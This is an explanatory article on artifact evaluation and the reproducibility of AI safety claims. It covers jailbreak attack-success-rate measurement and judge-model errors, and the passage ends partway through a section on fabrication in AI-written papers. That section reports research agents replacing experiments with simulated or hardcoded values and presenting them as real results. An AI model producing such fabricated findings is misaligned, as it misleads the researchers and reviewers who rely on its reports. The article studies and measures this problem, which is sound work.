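# Artifact evaluation and claim-to-evidence traceability in AI safety research

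## Claims, artifacts and what artifact evaluation certifies

Artifact evaluation is a formal check, usually by a scientific conference committee, that the materials behind a paper exist, run and yield the results the paper reports. Computer scientists call these materials artifacts, and they include code, data, prompts, saved models and logs. A paper and its artifacts have claim-to-evidence traceability if a reader can follow recorded steps from a number in the text back to the artifact that supports it. Both matter in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because many of its findings are measurements of how a particular model behaved at a particular time.

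A small invented result shows what there is to check. Suppose a paper reports that a language model refuses 94% of a fixed set of 500 harmful prompts, which makes 470 refusals. That statement is a claim: it could be true or false, and evidence can support it. It rests on at least these artifacts:

- The prompts, in their exact wording.
- The checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the model that answered them. Developers often save many checkpoints in one training run, and these do not all behave alike.
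- The judge model, a second language model that reads each answer and decides whether it counts as a refusal.
- The scoring rubric, the written instructions for the judge. If an answer opens with a warning and then helps anyway, the rubric has to settle whether that is a refusal.
- The per-prompt scores: 500 rows with one verdict each, ideally with the model's answer alongside.

The 94% is the average of the scores in that last file. Tracing it means finding the script that computed the average, the score file that went into the script, and then the judge, rubric, answers, checkpoint and prompts behind the scores. This requires a provenance record, which stores the details of how a result was produced: code version, data hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file), model version, random seed, settings and output file. Without that record, readers can't tell whether this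 checkpoint produced these scores, even if all five artifacts are public.

### How the 94% can fail

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the field's conference proceedings, defined the terms that most committees now use. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' artifacts, and replicable if the group can obtain it with artifacts it developed itself.

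Reproducibility fails if a second team downloads everything, runs the script and gets 88%. This might happen if the paper gave only the product name of the judge model and its developer has since updated the model. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires only that the new result agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and that the difference not change the paper's main claims. Here one can calculate the tolerance. If the model samples its answers at random and its true refusal rate is 94%, the gap between two runs over the same 500 prompts has a standard deviation of at most √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. A rerun at 92% is therefore unremarkable, but one at 88% is four standard deviations away and needs an explanation.

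A result can fail to replicate even when the rerun succeeds. A third team keeps the model, since the claim is about that model, but writes its own 500 harmful prompts and rubric, and finds a refusal rate of 70%. The original figure may still be right for the original prompts, but it no longer supports the conclusion most people drew from it, that the model refuses harmful requests in general.

A measurement is valid if it captures what the claim describes. Suppose the rubric tells the judge to count every answer that contains an apology as a refusal, and in 100 of the 470 "refusals" the model apologises and then gives the instructions. The real refusal rate is 74%, but every rerun will return 94% again. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) write in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that, in research on AI in computer security, a check that consists mainly of rerunning code often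 misses flaws in the method.

Even plain reproducibility is hard to achieve in the neighbouring field of AI in security. Olszewski and colleagues, whose survey Heye and colleagues build on, manually reviewed 744 papers from four leading conferences. Only 298 came with artifacts, and 20% of the repositories they tested reproduced the published results.

### The first committee

Artifact evaluation started at ESEC/FSE 2011, a software engineering conference. Its programme chair, Andreas Zeller, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run a committee that would examine the artifacts behind the accepted papers. Krishnamurthi (2012) recalled in *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* that a field centred on software was not evaluating the software in its own papers. This left room for sloppiness and occasionally dishonesty, and it disadvantaged people who took the trouble to build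 and test their ideas.

Colleagues whom the organisers consulted objected that packaging an artifact takes time, that companies might not want to share theirs, and that authors who feared a bad verdict might skip the conference. To keep the risk to authors low, the organisers opened artifact submission only after the paper decisions were out. They also let authors keep a negative verdict private and did not require anyone to make anything public.

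The committee had 12 members, all PhD students or recent graduates, on the theory that they knew current tools better than senior reviewers and had more time. Two members examined each artifact. The organisers invited artifacts for all 34 accepted papers and received 14, of which Krishnamurthi reported that 7 met or exceeded expectations. One artifact failed because a student had sent the wrong version. Some authors repaired their artifacts within a day or two, but the committee had already disbanded.

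Reviewers in that first round had to judge the artifact against the expectations that the paper set, Krishnamurthi wrote, "no matter how low or incorrect those might be". In the refusal example, a faulty rubric would have passed under this rule if the paper described it accurately.

### What each badge certifies

The practice spread through programming-language and software conferences over the following decade. Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) report in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* that the first badge in the programming-language community, a small emblem printed on the paper, appeared at the OOPSLA conference in 2013. They also report that by 2020 about 90% of eligible papers at PLDI, another programming-language conference, came with artifacts. Beyer and Winter (2025) date the ACM initiative behind the five present badges to 2017. The table follows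 the current wording of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences whose criteria build on the ACM's 2020 version.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Relevant artifacts sit in a permanent public archive under a DOI, a lasting identifier | Whether anything runs |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The artifacts are documented, relevant to the paper and reasonably complete, and the software runs | Whether the output matches the paper's numbers |
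| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | As for Functional, with documentation and structure good enough for others to build on | Whether the output matches the paper's numbers |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Whether the result survives new prompts, code or data |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts | Whether both teams measured the right thing |

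For the 94% claim, an Available badge means that readers can download the prompts. A Functional badge means that the script also runs and prints a percentage. Only a Reproduced badge means that someone else got roughly 94%.

Available, the lowest badge, certifies very little. ETAPS would in principle give it to an artifact that partly contradicts the paper, and secartifacts, a site with guidance for security conferences, warns that reviewers who award it have not checked that the code runs. ETAPS says an ordinary committee can never award Replicated, the highest badge, because it works with what the authors provide. ETAPS is cautious even about Reproduced, because the definition refers to "a subsequent study" and a few weeks of committee review may not count as one. Winter and colleagues report that the community still disagrees about this.

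In 2020 the ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences, but it did not change the badges it had already awarded. A "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore certifies what "Results Reproduced" certifies today, a rerun with the authors' own artifacts. The first version of the ACM's policy describes such a rerun as a weak test, though an important first step.

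No badge covers the security of the code either. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran automated scanners over 1,388 artifacts from the four top security conferences and judged 44.8% of the reviewed warnings to be relevant to security. Some of the flagged code is dangerous only when somebody reuses it in a live service.

### From submission to badge

The 2026 timetable of CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, is typical. CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* gives these steps:

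1. Authors learn on 17 April whether their paper is in, and have until 22 April to register an artifact and until 27 April to submit it.
2. From 28 April to 3 May reviewers run a smoke test, a quick trial of whether the package installs and starts.
3. Authors get five days to fix what broke.
4. The full review takes about two weeks, and the committee announces its decisions on 29 May.

Venues differ in what the package must contain, and SPIN, a meeting on software verification, has some of the more detailed requirements. SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* calls for a virtual machine or container (a sealed copy of the working environment), a checksum of the archive, commands for the smoke test and the full reproduction, an estimate of how long each takes, and a statement of which claims the artifact supports. If the full experiment would take months to run, authors should add a demonstration that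 finishes in about a day. The package may not access the internet unless the chairs agree, so a safety experiment that uses a judge model on a company's servers would need their permission.

Each artifact usually gets at least two reviewers, who know the authors' identities but stay anonymous themselves. Reviewers and authors can communicate during the review. At POPL, a programming-language conference, the submission system forwards reviewers' questions to the authors immediately, and the authors can reply or fix the artifact right away. In 2011, by contrast, authors could not correct a wrong upload. The OOPSLA 2026 committee says it aims to get artifacts accepted wherever possible, and SPLASH, the event that includes OOPSLA, reports that almost all artifacts earn at least one badge. A badge therefore shows that an artifact met a standard, often with help, but gives little indication of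 how it compares with other artifacts.

### Before or after acceptance

At most venues, artifact evaluation still comes after the decision to accept a paper and cannot change it. Authors at PLDI 2026 may submit an artifact only after their paper is accepted. PACT's *Artifact Submission* states that evaluation at the 2026 computer-architecture conference is voluntary and does not influence the final decision, and ETAPS's *ESOP, FoSSaCS and iFS Artifact Evaluation* states that evaluation will not affect acceptance in 2027. For its 2027 edition, NDSS, a security symposium, makes artifact submission optional and takes artifacts shortly after acceptance or conditional acceptance. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* describes the same arrangement for 2026.

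The exceptions apply only to tool papers, whose contribution is a piece of software. SPIN 2026 considers a full tool paper only if its artifact earns at least the Functional badge. TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems, used artifact results when reviewing tool papers in 2025, and ETAPS's *TACAS 2027* keeps artifact evaluation mandatory for them. Research papers at TACAS do not require it.

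The broadest requirement is at USENIX Security, one of the four main security conferences. For 2026, it required authors to make artifacts available during review or explain in an appendix why they could not. Acceptance then stayed conditional until the artifact committee had confirmed that everything promised was in a permanent archive, which a GitHub page did not satisfy. Papers lost their acceptance if their authors withheld artifacts without a reason that satisfied the reviewers. This condition covered only availability. According to the USENIX call, final papers in the second cycle were due on 11 June, a week before the deadline for the optional checks of whether artifacts work and reproduce the results. A paper with the 94% claim could therefore appear in the proceedings before anyone on the committee had tried to reproduce that figure.

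Reviewers might want artifact evaluations when they decide on papers. In 2011 the ESEC/FSE programme committee discussed 58 papers, and after each decision the paper's reviewers said whether an artifact evaluation would have helped. For 29 papers, all the reviewers thought it would have answered important questions. Krishnamurthi cautioned that the organisers were in the room, which may have raised the number of favourable votes. The votes don't show whether badges or checklists change which papers get accepted.

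### The checklist in machine learning

Much safety research appears at machine learning conferences, where artifact committees are less common. PACT lists eight venues where the practice is established, mostly in systems and architecture. MLSys is the only machine learning conference on the list.

NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, took a lighter approach. In 2019 it started a reproducibility programme led by the computer scientist Joelle Pineau. The programme encouraged authors to release their code, invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers, and added a checklist for authors to complete at submission. The checklist covered how they had split the data, which settings they had tried, how many runs each number was based on, what the error bars meant, and what hardware they had used.

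The list has since grown well beyond reproducibility. The first item in the 2025 edition is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions. The next items cover limitations, proofs, the information needed to reproduce the main results, access to code and data, experimental settings, statistical significance and computing resources. Later items cover ethics, safeguards against misuse, licences, research with human participants and the use of language models in the work. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. A paper is not rejected for an honest "no", but it is rejected if the checklist is missing.

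The checklist contains authors' promises about their own paper, whereas in artifact evaluation a committee checks the artifact. The refusal paper would have a "yes" for open code and data, and reviewers could look at the repository if they had time, but no committee would routinely run the code.

Reviewers' scarcest resource is time. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS submissions rose about 128% in five years, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. It also reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 papers, each of which had been read by at least three reviewers. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the result, but a reference to a nonexistent paper is about the easiest false statement to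 catch, far easier than a score file from the wrong checkpoint.

ESEC/FSE 2011 needed 12 people to evaluate 14 artifacts. At that ratio, evaluating one artifact for each paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would take roughly 4,500 people. Meanwhile, the cost of producing a paper is falling, since systems such as Sakana's AI Scientist can now generate whole papers, including the experiments.

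## Why published safety results fail to reproduce

Outside reviewers, however many there are, cannot check some of the most important claims in AI safety, because the developers who make those claims keep the necessary artifacts private. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that researchers in most of machine learning are expected to disclose more when more depends on the result, but that the claims that justify releasing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) are often the hardest for anyone else to reproduce.

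Secrecy is one reason published safety results fail to reproduce, but some results with open code also change when another team uses a different judge model or queries a newer version of the system.

### Withheld evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues rank claims by how much depends on them. An accuracy score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test with public code, weights and test images, ranks lowest. A pass rate on a safety benchmark has higher stakes, but readers usually get only the summary figure. A red-team report, which describes testers' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, often comes without the protocol they followed. A developer's conclusion about a model's systemic risk ranks highest and can shape regulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of such conclusions as near zero.

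They also list what a reader would need to check five common types of claim, and what developers usually leave out.

| Type of claim | Example | What a check requires | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark | Prompts, judge protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
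| Effect of safety training | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the reward model that scored outputs during training, evaluation pipeline, base checkpoint | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
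| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards | Those prompts, the principles used in training, rubric, checkpoint | Prompts and rubric |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

The ranking is a judgement, informed partly by indices of company transparency. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not try to reproduce a sample of claims of each type. Part of the inversion is also easy to explain, because the prompts that would let an outsider verify that a model can't help build a weapon might be useful to someone who wants to build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and propose tiers of disclosure with confidential review instead of full publication.

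Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as their main example because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published outside evaluations. However, key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

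*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40.69, which the abstract gives as 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, most companies with scores in both years lost points: Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the index as evidence about the industry as a whole, but they put the year's fall at 9 points for a weighted average of flagship developers, which readers can't derive from the headline averages.

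Wan and colleagues report that companies publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, so a reader can't rule out that a model did well because it had already seen the questions. Transparency scores averaged 40 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, a spread that Wan and colleagues think mostly reflects how much priority each company gives to transparency. The average doesn't measure the share of safety claims that reproduce, because many of the indicators behind it cover other matters, such as energy use.

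### Success rates that measure different things

Even if a developer released everything, a second team could get a very different number by counting differently. Much of this problem involves the attack success rate, the standard measure in tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The rate is the share of harmful requests for which a person or program judged the attack successful.

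Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each such rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate captures the probability it is supposed to estimate. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

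They found a close parallel in a published jailbreak paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one on the same model. For the new method, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising. For the established method they had generated one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

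1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 392, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 98%. A method that almost never works on a single attempt can therefore score close to 100%, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested 160 requests without a jailbreak. They took the requests from a large published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 50 times, under settings that made its answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from the number of attempts.

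Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for an explanation of the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, arguably violate it for seven, and not violate it for two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented them as a failure of the company's safeguards.

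The choice of scorer can matter even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the same 50 requests for each. They scored the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases.
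- A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gave each response a risk score.
- A judge model applied a written rubric that asked whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing.

One category of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under keyword matching, 94 under the classifier and 4 under the rubric-based judge. It ranked first of the eight categories under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the judge. When the researchers read the final responses from one model, they found that 31 of 50 were versions of the request rather than answers to it. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

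The 2.7% may not be the true figure, because nobody has validated this judge against independent labels in this setting. The judge also isn't always the strictest scorer. Another method had no successes under the classifier but 56 out of 150 under the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many attempts each method got. On one of the models, method A originally scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and method B scored 32% with one. With a limit of five responses for both, A fell to 16% and B rose to 66%. The change also cut A from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment and claim no statistical significance. Still, A went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind, while the standard error of the gap between two rates over 50 requests is at most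 10 points, assuming independent results.

The same problem affects refusal rates like the 94% in the earlier example. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 their 50 requests without a jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was zero according to all three scorers. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the judge and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. A developer who tests each prompt once and a critic who tests it 100 times could both report honestly and disagree completely about whether the model is safe.

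### Judges that agree overall and miss the successes

Researchers usually defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with humans or with a stronger model. High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate), and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (its false positive rate). The rate it reports will on average be

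TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate (α) of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

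The distortion can be far larger if one kind of response is rare. Suppose 790 of 1,000 responses refuse and 210 comply, and a judge labels every refusal correctly but mislabels 200 of the compliant responses. The judge labels 800 responses correctly, so its agreement is 80%, but it reports a compliance rate of 1% instead of 21%. Labelling every response a refusal would give 79% agreement.

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), independent researcher Bin Safi found judges that behave much like this. Bin Safi collected four sets of 900 responses to jailbreak attempts and had different judge models label the same responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish under the same rubric. The reference label for each response was the majority of three labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. The table shows the counts for one set, whose responses came from Google's Gemma 3 12B.

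| Judge | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small, run locally) | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of these responses but identified none as compliant. Always answering "refusal" would have produced 71.6% agreement. The twentyfold gap in reported success comes from another set of responses, generated by Qwen2.5 7B. On that set, Llama 3.1 8B reported the lowest compliance rate, 1.0%, compared with 16.9% for the reference and 24.8% for the highest judge.

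The small judges labeled most of the compliant responses they missed as evasive. The rubric described evasive answers partly by their style, such as disclaimers or an educational overview, and Bin Safi suggests that the small judges matched the style and overlooked the harmful content inside it. Testing that explanation would require changing the judges' instructions, which the study didn't do. gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, so size alone doesn't explain the misses. Bin Safi retracted a ranking of judges by size that appeared in an earlier version of the analysis.

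The study measures disagreement among judges because the responses had no known correct labels. Human annotators rated 89 of the responses in the table's set, and after weighting, their compliance rate was 28.2%, compared with 14.9% for the reference on the same items. This small sample suggests that the reference itself may be too lenient on the model, and that the local judge missed even more than the table implies. The finding covers four small general-purpose models asked for a one-word verdict, not classifiers trained specifically for safety, which Bin Safi did not test.

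Researchers often choose small local judges for reproducibility, since the judges' weights never change and they can be set to give the same answer each time. Anyone who reran Llama 3.1 8B on these 900 responses should find zero compliance again. The four counts in its row reveal the problem, because 180 evasions alongside no compliance should prompt a reader to check the evasions. Printing those counts takes no extra work and requires no human labels.

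### Models and numbers that change

An unannounced update to a judge model that runs on a company's servers can change its verdicts, and an update to the model under test can change its responses. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, an evaluation might cover an intermediate training checkpoint, a launch candidate, a version with its refusals relaxed, a stand-in for the deployed system or the production system itself. They list checkpoint drift among the uncertainties that authors should declare, but don't measure how large it is.

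A judge's labels can also change when the model has not. In Bin Safi's study, the reference judge's three votes disagreed on 12.1% of responses in one set and 9.9% in another. These flips largely cancelled out over 900 responses, and on the first set the judge's compliance rate varied only between 16.6% and 17.0%. A team that reruns a hosted judge later and finds that a tenth of the labels differ has therefore learned little about whether the model changed. A five-point change in the overall rate makes a model update a plausible explanation, but only if the original team recorded how much the judge varied at the time.

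Published numbers also change because researchers find mistakes. A well-documented case comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a regularly updated web page that gives each system a time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert would need, at which the system should succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR runs the system on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve:

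probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit should choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In March, METR (2026) explained that its code had also been penalising large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, and few tasks are long enough to show where their success drops to half, so the shallower curves reached 50% at longer task lengths and overstated these models' horizons. The penalty also understated the horizons of weak models.

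METR's correction of 3 March 2026 cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had added the model to the page eleven days earlier, so anyone who copied its figure before the correction has a number that no longer matches the source.

They can at least find out why, because METR keeps a dated log of updates, publishes its analysis code and raw data, and gives the formula with and without the penalty in its March post. A reader can fit both versions and see the difference. METR does not identify who found the mistake in its account, so we can't conclude from this case that outside scrutiny caught it. But the data did let people try other analyses. Gus Hamilton, for example, had looked into fitting a different kind of curve, and METR included that curve among the alternatives in its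 March post.

The mistake looks less serious when compared with the effects of those alternatives. Across reasonable choices of curve, the estimate for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. The published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction, are wide enough to contain most of these changes. In a January post for METR (2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

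Outsiders can recalculate the curve from the public data, but they can't rerun most of the experiment because about 85% of the tasks are private. Some of the inputs are also less certain than they look in a spreadsheet. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, it had timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the best available figure for the true length.

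### What better records would fix

Records are most useful when the model being tested keeps changing. A second team can use a version identifier to check whether it is testing the same checkpoint, and a change log to see why two published figures differ. If the developer has withdrawn the old checkpoint, however, researchers outside the company can use the identifier only to establish that they cannot rerun the test.

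Much of the confusion over scoring would also go away if authors saved every response along with its verdict. Others could then calculate the success rate for one attempt or for fifty, or run a different judge over the same text. Few authors keep these records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

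Good records can also expose decisions that authors might not think to report. Bin Safi still had the labels that Claude Opus 5 gave before a series of rulings on how to apply the rubric. Comparing them with the new labels showed that the rulings had raised the share of responses counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, though the responses themselves had not changed.

Better record-keeping would not fix secrecy, since a developer can keep perfect records and publish none of them. It also can't settle what a measurement should count. When Bin Safi's reference judge called a response evasive, human annotators agreed with it less than half the time, and more careful logging would not have settled who was right. A complete log of the 160-request study would show that someone had counted an explanation of website subscriptions as a safety failure, but the researchers would still have to decide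 that it wasn't one.

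## What goes wrong in papers written by AI systems

Even a complete log is useful only if the experiment it records took place. That is usually a safe assumption when people do the research, but it is less safe when an AI system did most of the experiments and writing. The score file may exist, the script may run, and every number in the paper may match the file, even though nobody tested a model.

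### How an error travels through the pipeline

Most of these systems divide the work among agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a typical example at the company Analemma and describe it in *FARS*. Ideation agents read the literature and write a proposal. A planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, an experiment agent carries them out, and a writing stage turns the saved results into a manuscript. The stages exchange files through a shared workspace, so each agent works mainly from what the previous one wrote down.

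Suppose a system like this has to measure the refusal rate from the earlier example, but the experiment agent can't reach the judge model. It writes a stand-in function that labels each answer a refusal with probability 0.94, and saves 500 verdicts. The next agent averages the verdicts, gets about 94% and draws a chart. The writing agent takes the result from the file and the method from the plan, which still specifies a judge model and a rubric. A final check compares the manuscript with the score file and finds no discrepancy.

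The error arose where the code departed from the plan, and no later step compares the two. Rerunning the script won't reveal the error either, because it will return about 94% again, with small differences that look like ordinary sampling noise. A committee that only reran the script could award a Results Reproduced badge.

FARS has some protection against this. A second agent reviews how the experiment agent intends to carry out each item, and software later checks that the outputs are complete, but a file of 500 simulated verdicts would pass this check. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that deviations from a plan are difficult to detect afterwards when the same agent runs the experiment and reports on it.

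### Checking 6,978 claims against the code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE* (2026), measured how often papers and code part ways. Their tool, FabScore, gives a coding agent a paper and its repository and takes it through four stages:

1. The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, and every figure, as a separate claim. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds.
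2. It reads the code, data and logs without running anything, and looks for contradictions with the paper. Many claims need no further work.
3. For claims that are still open, it runs the relevant experiment.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 generated papers that came with code. They group the two verdicts for claims that the agent couldn't settle, so the table does too.

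| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims | Commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a run supports the claim | 50.0% | |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The repository has no relevant code, or too little to decide | 28.8% | |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different input data from those in the paper | 1.4% | Mock data in place of real data (64.6%) |
| Experiment fabrication | The code implements a different procedure | 16.8% | Simulated or hardcoded values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%) |
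| Result fabrication | The procedure matches but the reported number does not | 3.0% | Conflict with saved logs or result files (85.9%) |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims. If a claim has more than one problem, FabScore records only the first in the order data, experiment, result.

"Fabrication" here means a mismatch, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. FabScore doesn't test for intent, and its categories include wrong dataset names and ordinary bugs, which caused 3.5% of the experiment fabrications. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the mismatches arise because the proposed method is too complex for the system to implement, so it takes a shortcut. The shortcut may be labelled in the code. One conference submission reported a 15–30% improvement over earlier methods on real datasets, but its repository contained no such comparison, only scores typed into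 a script. A comment in the code, left out of the paper, described the data as synthetic, "for demonstration".

The rates differ greatly between sources. AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the primary author, though people could contribute.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated |
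|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The overall figure of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix, so it isn't an estimate for generated papers in general. The papers also come from different generations of models. AI Scientist used models from 2024. Unlike MLR-Agent, it worked from code templates with fixed datasets, which may be why FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers.

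A low fabrication rate can also mean that the agent had little to check. More than two thirds of claims in the accepted Agents4Science papers were unverifiable. Counting only the claims that FabScore could settle raises the fabricated share from 11.7% to about 37% in these papers, and from 21.2% to about 30% across all 144 papers. Leaving out the code behind a doubtful number therefore makes a paper look better on the headline measure.

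The claims are also not independent, since one hardcoded function can invalidate every number in a table. Counting papers instead of claims avoids this problem. FabScore found at least one fabrication in 69 of the 144 papers (48%).

### How far to trust the count

Six people with experience in AI research checked the fabrications that FabScore had detected in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each detection and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore's label for 119 of the 142. Most of the disagreements were over cases that the experts called experiment fabrication. FabScore had labelled these result fabrication because the agent had found a conflict with the logs but had not traced it to the code. The true share of experiment fabrication may therefore be a little higher than the table shows.

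Chen and colleagues didn't measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the tool finds, because people would have had to check every claim in every paper. But their data suggest that recall is low. They ran the same 30 papers through a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 alarms. FabScore's main agent, Claude Code, found 142 fabrications in those papers. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications, and its recall was at most 53%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because they considered false accusations more serious than missed fabrications. That is reasonable when accusing individual papers, but it makes the 21.2% more likely to be too low than too high.

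The explanations for the fabrications are less certain than the detections, because a Claude model proposed the list of causes and another run of the same model sorted the fabrications by cause. Percentages such as 44.6% are therefore based on a language model's classification.

### An alignment paper whose arithmetic works

One of FabScore's examples concerns AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Li and Song (2025) argue in *Co-Alignment* that people and AI systems should adapt to each other, instead of the AI system adapting to fixed human preferences. They test their training method, BiCA, on a navigation task in an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The AI system sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Its partner, a second neural network standing in for a human, sees the whole map, and the two exchange short messages. The success rate is the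 share of attempts that reach the goal within 80 steps.

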